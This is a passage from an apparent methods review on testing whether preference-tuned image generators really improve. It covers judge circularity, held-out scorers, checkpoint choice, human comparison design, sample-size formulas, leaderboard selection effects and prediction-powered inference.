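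Marjit and colleagues trained compact judges to imitate a large one, using 250,000 examples that Qwen3-VL-235B had written and no human ratings. They report that these judges correlate better overall with human judgement than existing evaluators do. But a developer who trained a generator with a Qwen judge and graded it with one of these would still be using two closely related judges, even if their names differed.

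### Rankings that held and rankings that moved

Regrading the same images with a second judge can expose some of this circularity. In *MDMR-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro writes the checklists and answers them. Because Google also makes two of the generators, Zheng and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.4 and changed nothing else.

| Generator | Developer | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
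| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 88.8 | 86.4 | −2.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 85.1 | 81.2 | −3.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 81.2 | 78.4 | −2.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 78.8 | 74.7 | −4.1 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 77.8 | 75.5 | −2.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 77.5 | 75.2 | −2.3 |

When the judge was switched to one from OpenAI, the top three generators kept their places and the next three changed order. GPT-Image-2's lead over Nano Banana Pro grew from 3.7 to 5.2 points. On average, scores for Google's generators fell about one point more than scores for OpenAI's, but ByteDance's fell nearly as much as Google's, even though ByteDance made neither judge. If the judges favour their own companies' generators here, the effect is about one point.

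An effect of that size cannot reorder the leaders, but it could easily reorder the three generators below them, whose original scores were within 1.3 points of one another. Seedream 4.0 and 5.0 swapped places on one part of the benchmark when Zheng and colleagues repeated the generation and grading with the same judge. The test also kept Gemini's checklists, so it could not detect anything missing from them.

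Shen and colleagues regraded 12 inpainting models with Qwen3-VL, and the change of judge altered the rankings on EditBench. Their ensemble-tuned BrushNet came seventh under GPT-4 and second under Qwen3-VL, while HD-Painter went from second to fifth.

The gains from tuning were more consistent between the two judges, and both gave the tuned models higher scores. On EditBench, tuning raised BrushNet's score by 4.0 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 3.6 with Qwen3-VL, and FLUX.1 Fill's by 4.8 and 3.0. On the other test set, the gains measured with Qwen3-VL were about half to two-thirds the size of those measured with GPT-4.

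In the Arena study, too, the Gemini and GPT-5.4 judges agreed that the final models had improved, but each judge's result was far from the human one for one of the two generators. Some researchers now routinely report separate results from two developers' judges. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does so on OneIG-Bench, with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B. It also estimates that scores based on one image per prompt vary by 1.3 to 2.4 points between runs, depending on the generator, so a disagreement of that size between two papers' judges may come from this variation rather than from the judges.

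### What each kind of grader can catch

An ensemble can catch a generator that has exploited an error unique to one scorer, because the other scorers won't give the resulting outputs high scores. It also helps when two scorers have opposite preferences, such as for brighter or darker images. Adding more preference scorers gives little protection against visible faults that most of them miss, such as duplicated limbs.

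An object detector can catch errors in attractive images. If a prompt asks for three apples and the image shows two, PickScore may still give it a high score, but counting the apples reveals the error. The detector's result also comes with a reason that a person can check. *NegT2IBench* records whether an image failed because of an undetected object, a wrong count or something the prompt had ruled out. When an object is undetected, the detector may be at fault. *SANEval* (2026) had four annotators review 24,012 detections and traced each false positive either to the detector or to the language models that interpret its output.

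Vision-language judges can catch problems that nobody built a detector for. Kao and colleagues describe a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator trained on HPSv3 added a person the prompt had not mentioned, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Their rules penalized the image for departing from the prompt. A researcher can also ask a judge directly about a suspected habit, whatever the prompt was. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, InternVL3.5-38B answers four fixed yes-or-no questions about unrequested styles for every test image. If a tuned generator has started to put a sunset in every landscape, a researcher who thinks to ask the judge about sunsets will find it.

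## How to test whether a gain is real

Any grader may share an error with the scorer that trained a model, so a convincing test depends on choices the developer makes before seeing the results, such as which graders to keep out of training, which checkpoint to grade and which people to ask for judgments. The steps below go in order from the first training run to the final human comparison.

### List every scorer that influenced the model

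Besides the training rewards, the list should include the models that labelled preference pairs or wrote checklists, the filters on the training data, and any judge that helped choose a checkpoint or a setting. Without a full list, readers can't tell which graders are independent. The list should go back to pretraining where possible, because developers filtered Stable Diffusion's original training images with the LAION aesthetic predictor.

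*ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) sets a good example in how it reports its scorers. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several scorers at once and tested whether changing each scorer's weight during the noise-removal steps helps. A check on the number of objects, for example, can give useful feedback as soon as the rough layout appears. Their appendix lists nine scorers, with each one's architecture, score range and role. They also disclose that they ran two of the held-out scorers while studying when each scorer becomes informative, and that those results did not affect training.

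### Hold out graders by ancestry

Developers should check a grader's backbone, its preference data and who built it, not just its name. Chen and colleagues trained on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, plus either a text-reading program (the text setting) or GenEval's object checks (the object setting). They graded with four other scorers. The last two columns show how many of 15 matched comparisons their method won against training with constant weights.

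| Held-out scorer | Link to a training scorer | Text setting | Object setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | Same CLIP ViT-L/14 backbone as CLIPScore | 12 | 10 |
| HPSv3 | Developers and prompts in common with HPSv2 | 11 | 10 |
| ImageReward | Prompts from the same source as most of HPSv2's | 13 | 9 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | None obvious | 11 | 9 |

None of the four scorers was used in training, but only UnifiedReward-2, which is built on Qwen3-VL, has no obvious link to the scorers that were. UnifiedReward-2 gave nearly the same counts as the other three, so the links don't seem to have mattered much here.

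Chen and colleagues' matched design is a strength. They used five sets of weights and three random seeds, which gave 15 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same weights and seed, and both made their test images from the same random seeds. If the two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least 13 of the 15 comparisons less than 0.5% of the time, at least 11 about 6% of the time, and at least 9 about 30% of the time. The text results are therefore fairly convincing and the object results are weak. The evidence for both is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because runs with the same seed share a preliminary stage of training and so aren't fully independent.

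Using graders that measure something the training reward ignores also helps. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* trains on text accuracy and grades overall quality. On a small version of FLUX.2, ordinary DPO raised text accuracy from 0.55 to 0.83 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 9.07 to 7.88. The paper's method raised text accuracy less, to 0.72, but increased the HPSv3 score to 9.54. The paper argues that this kind of damage is harder to notice when the training reward is PickScore, because PickScore already rates the whole image.

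### Publish the whole table, with the untuned model in it

A developer who grades with six scorers and reports the best three can make almost any method look good. Publishing the results for every pairing of training scorer and grading scorer prevents this.

The table needs a row for the untuned model, as Chen and colleagues' results in the object setting show.

| Scorer | Role | Untuned | Constant weights | *ReCAST* |
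|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Training | 0.213 | 0.313 | 0.312 |
| ImageReward | Held out | 1.024 | 1.198 | 1.289 |
| Aesthetic predictor | Held out | 5.95 | 5.86 | 5.97 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | Held out | 2.68 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| HPSv3 | Held out | 9.19 | 8.02 | 8.58 |

Chen and colleagues' method beats constant weights on every held-out scorer, but its HPSv3 score is still below the untuned model's. Without the untuned column, the table would show four improvements and no loss. HPSv2 and HPSv3 scores also moved in opposite directions, so HPSv3 was a useful check on HPSv2 in this setting, even though the two scorers come from the same series.

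Chen and colleagues trained each run on several scorers, so they can't show the effect of training on each scorer alone. They come close by doubling the weight of one scorer at a time. In the text setting, doubling HPSv2's weight changed the HPSv3 score from 12.86 to 12.67 with constant weights and from 13.16 to 13.44 with their own method. Both changes are within the variation between seeds, so they don't clearly show that training on HPSv2 inflated the score from its successor, HPSv3.

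They also had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the two methods on 1,000 prompts in the text setting. Their method won 57 percent of the comparisons on average, ranging from 48 to 65 percent across the five sets of weights. This is good evidence that their method beats constant weights in the text setting. But the comparison left out the untuned model and the study had no human raters, so it did not test whether people prefer either model to the original.

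### Compare methods at equal drift, and report diversity

Two methods can differ in their final scores only because one has trained further. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, DPO with a penalty on drift reached 0.92 on text accuracy and 8.58 on HPSv3, while the paper's method reached 0.87 and 9.46. The paper's method might lose its HPSv3 advantage if it trained until its text accuracy was also 0.92.

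The remedy is to compare methods at the same drift, or to compare their drift at the same training score. Passaro and colleagues took the second approach. For each training run, they graded the first checkpoint to reach a set GenEval score, and a method qualified only if all three of its runs reached that score. They also tuned the drift penalty of the main rival method so that their own method wasn't compared with a poorly tuned one.

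One study measured drift by generating 64 images per prompt and comparing the tuned model's images with the original's using a Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of image features. At a GenEval score of about 0.95, one older method had a drift of 159 and a diversity of 0.095, while another had a drift of 114 and a diversity of 0.155. GenEval scores alone would have made the two methods look equal. Measuring the images directly also avoids the weaknesses of KL divergence.

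Passaro and colleagues also applied a rule that more papers could copy. They didn't count a metric's result as a win or a loss if the metric used the same image encoder as one of their training rewards, or a closely related one. Their largest gain in diversity, 29 percent, passed this rule but is still doubtful. The model was trained on one branch of DreamSim, the visual similarity model, and graded with another. The branches have different backbones, but both belong to a model fitted to human judgements of similarity. The 13 percent gain from another version of the method is safer evidence, because that version used no image encoder in its reward.

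### Choose the checkpoint without the final grader

Picking the best of several checkpoints is a small version of best-of-n, so the grader that picks the winner will tend to overrate it.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the stopping point in advance, as Chen and colleagues did by always grading the last checkpoint. If a developer expects quality to peak and then decline, they can use a development grader to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts, then use the final grader to score that checkpoint once on another set. Changing only the grader isn't enough, because the chosen checkpoint may suit the first set of prompts unusually well.

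Ban and colleagues did part of this in the Arena study. They retested the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts, but with the same Gemini judge they had used to choose it.

Final graders also need periodic checks against human judgement. GenEval's results agreed less with people's judgements as generators improved, even though the test never changed (see the section on detectors).

### Design the human comparison

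For each prompt, raters should see one output from the tuned model and one from the untuned model, in random left-right order and without labels. The prompts should be a random sample from the intended use, and none should have been used to train the model or choose a checkpoint.

Raters should answer separate questions about appeal and accuracy, because tuning can improve one and harm the other. The human test in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* had separate questions about text accuracy and visual quality, and it allowed ties. But the only rater was one of the paper's authors. Even with the labels hidden, an author who has spent months looking at a rival method's typical faults could recognize some of its outputs. Other studies should use similar questions but recruit independent raters.

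Outside raters have to guess the intention behind a stranger's prompt. Yan and Cheng point out that users often work out what they want by generating an image, looking at it and revising the prompt. The best raters for testing whether users will be happier are people judging outputs for their own prompts, as on Arena and the Pick-a-Pic site.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many translations to show a rater at once. Professional translators marked errors in English–Japanese translations and scored each one from 0 to 100. They took 78 seconds per passage with one translation on screen and 54 seconds with three. The average difference between two raters' scores also fell, from 20 points to 17. Showing four at once brought no further improvement.

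A translation's position on the screen had little effect on its score, but it scored slightly lower when a stronger translation appeared beside it. Average scores also changed with the layout, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations averaging 80.4 when raters saw them alone and 85.4 in pairs. Raters therefore need to see translations from a tuned model and its original in the same layout and with the same mix of other models' translations, or a difference in layout could produce a gain of five points.

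A study can check for a loss of diversity by showing some raters four images from each model and asking which set offers the better choice.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose people would choose the tuned model's output with probability $p$. To have an 80 percent chance of telling $p$ apart from one half, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

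independent comparisons. The first term in the numerator guards against false alarms and the second against missing a real difference.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52.8% | 2,500 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 70% | 47 |

The 52.8 percent in the first row is the win rate that Arena's votes implied for Ideogram 4. A test on 30 prompts reliably detects a difference only if the true win rate is about 75 percent or higher, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

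These numbers are affordable. At 30 seconds each, 780 comparisons take six and a half hours of rating.

A study that leaves ties out of its analysis needs more pairs. If raters call 30 percent of pairs a tie, it needs about 1,100 pairs to get 780 decisions. Leaving ties out also changes what the result means. With 38.5 percent wins, 31.5 percent losses and 30 percent ties, the tuned model wins 55 percent of the decided pairs but gets 53.5 percent if each tie counts as half a win. Papers should report all three percentages so readers can calculate either figure.

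Several votes on the same pair of outputs are not independent either. If $m$ people judge each pair and their votes have correlation $\rho$, the number of votes needed grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With five raters per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the study needs about 1,720 votes on 345 prompts instead of 780 votes on 780 prompts. Extra raters help measure how much people disagree, but extra prompts usually give more information per vote. The margin of error should account for the clustering of votes by prompt. One way is to resample whole prompts at random many times, keeping each prompt's votes together, and measure how much the win rate varies. Ban and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their automatic judges.

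A claim about a training method needs several training runs, and testing a single model on more prompts can't replace them. In Chen and colleagues' object setting, one set of constant weights gave an average ImageReward of 0.99 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.56, which is larger than most of the gains in this field. A large human study of a single run shows only whether people like that particular model.

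### When human votes are not independent

Human votes can be circular too. In the Arena study, the tuned model may have won votes partly by matching the tastes of the public whose earlier votes trained the scorer. A version trained with PickScore, which learned from a different site's users, did nearly as well with the Gemini judge and better with GPT-5.4, which suggests that this effect was small. But that comparison used only automatic judges. Raters recruited elsewhere could settle the question by comparing the same two models.

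Companies can also test many versions of a model on a leaderboard and release the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, Arena's leaderboard for language models, where one provider tested 27 private variants. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 10 variants raised the score by about 100 points, and a 100-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. The paper's experiments on the live leaderboard also found that submitting several variants gave an advantage, even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

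A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputes the size of the effect. In its simulation of 50 identical submissions, the scores differed negligibly. It also objects that the original simulation draws scores from a normal distribution, so the result depends entirely on the spread chosen for that distribution.

A rough calculation supports the rebuttal on this point. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so gaining 100 points this way requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena's published margin for the tuned FLUX.2-dev was ±13 points, implying a standard error of about 6.6. If text scores are equally precise, noise alone would add about 10 points to the best of 10 identical models and 13 points to the best of 27. That is still enough to change rankings, because only 3 points separated two of the leading image models in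 September 2026.

If the variants really differed and their scores had a spread of 65 points, nearly all of the winner's 100-point lead would be a true difference in how voters responded, and fresh votes would confirm it. The company would have selected the model that best suited the board's voters, which might not be the best model for anyone else.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that all providers may test several variants and that the bias from selection fades quickly as new votes arrive. The company also promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Waiting for fresh votes deals well with lucky scores but does nothing about selection for the voters' tastes. The programmer Simon Willison objects that private testing encourages companies to game the leaderboard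 and that withdrawing the other variants' scores hides useful information.

A human test has to use the exact model that the developer releases. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but users found it worse than models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the leaderboard may have been a slightly different one, "optimized for conversationality".

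Maverick also illustrates the risk that tuning makes outputs more persuasive to people who don't check them. Surge AI describes the leaderboard version answering a request for the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but not the time. The company reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one case, voters had preferred an answer that made up a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human ratings, so it has an interest in showing that public votes are poor. Its figure also looks too high to describe the leaderboard as a whole. Random votes would produce about the same rate of disagreement, and a leaderboard with votes that arbitrary could hardly separate strong models from weak ones.

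Experts can have a similar problem. The machine learning researchers in Goel and colleagues' study preferred the tuned model's research plans overall but found them less feasible. Neither case shows how much of the effect comes from haste. A study could measure this by giving half its raters a strict time limit and asking the other half to check each output against the prompt or a reliable source. If the tuned model's win rate is much higher among the hurried raters, part of its gain comes from presentation.

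### Correcting automatic scores with a small human sample

A few hundred human judgements leave a wide margin of error, while an automatic judge can compare thousands of outputs but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, combines the two. The automatic judge grades a large set of $N$ outputs. People grade a random sample of $n$ outputs from the same source, which the judge grades as well. With $f$ for the judge's verdict and $Y$ for the human one, the estimate is

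$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big).$$

The first term is the judge's average score on the large set. The second is the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the sample. Adding it removes the judge's bias on average, whatever the cause of that bias.

Suppose a judge prefers the tuned model on 64 percent of 10,000 prompts. People compare the outputs for another 400 prompts, chosen at random from the same source. The verdicts on those 400 are as follows.

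| | People prefer tuned | People prefer untuned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers tuned | 212 | 52 | 264 |
| Judge prefers untuned | 28 | 108 | 136 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

On this sample the judge gives the tuned model 66 percent and people give it 60 percent, so the correction is minus 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from the judge's result on the large set gives an estimate of 58 percent.

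The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

Here the first part is $0.23/10{,}000$ and the second is $0.196/400$, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 4.4 points. The 400 human votes alone would give 60 percent with a margin of 4.8 points. The judge alone would give 64 percent with a margin of only 0.9 points, but that estimate is probably wrong.

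The improvement from 4.8 to 4.4 is small because this judge agrees with people on only 80 percent of pairs. A refinement gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 58.8 percent and a margin of 4.0, as if the study had collected nearly 590 human votes instead of 400. With the simpler formula, a judge that agreed with people on 90 percent of pairs and had the same bias would reduce the margin to about 3.2. Agreement may be low when comparing a generator with its tuned version, since people often disagree about such pairs. In that case, the method mainly protects against bias and saves a modest amount of human work.

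The human labels must come from the tuned model's own outputs, because tuning can increase the judge's bias. If the 400 labelled pairs had come from two untuned models, the judge might have been only 1 point too generous on them, and the corrected figure would have been 63 percent, with most of the bias still in it. MintAdjust, the correction for translation metrics, has the same weakness. Labels collected for one checkpoint also can't be reused for a later one, which may have learned to exploit a new error.

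The sample must also be random. If people label only the pairs on which two judges disagree, the average difference no longer describes the full set unless the analysis reweights the pairs to account for how they were chosen. The method also corrects the judge only towards the people who supplied the labels, so if they were hurried or all came from one public board, the estimate reflects their biases.
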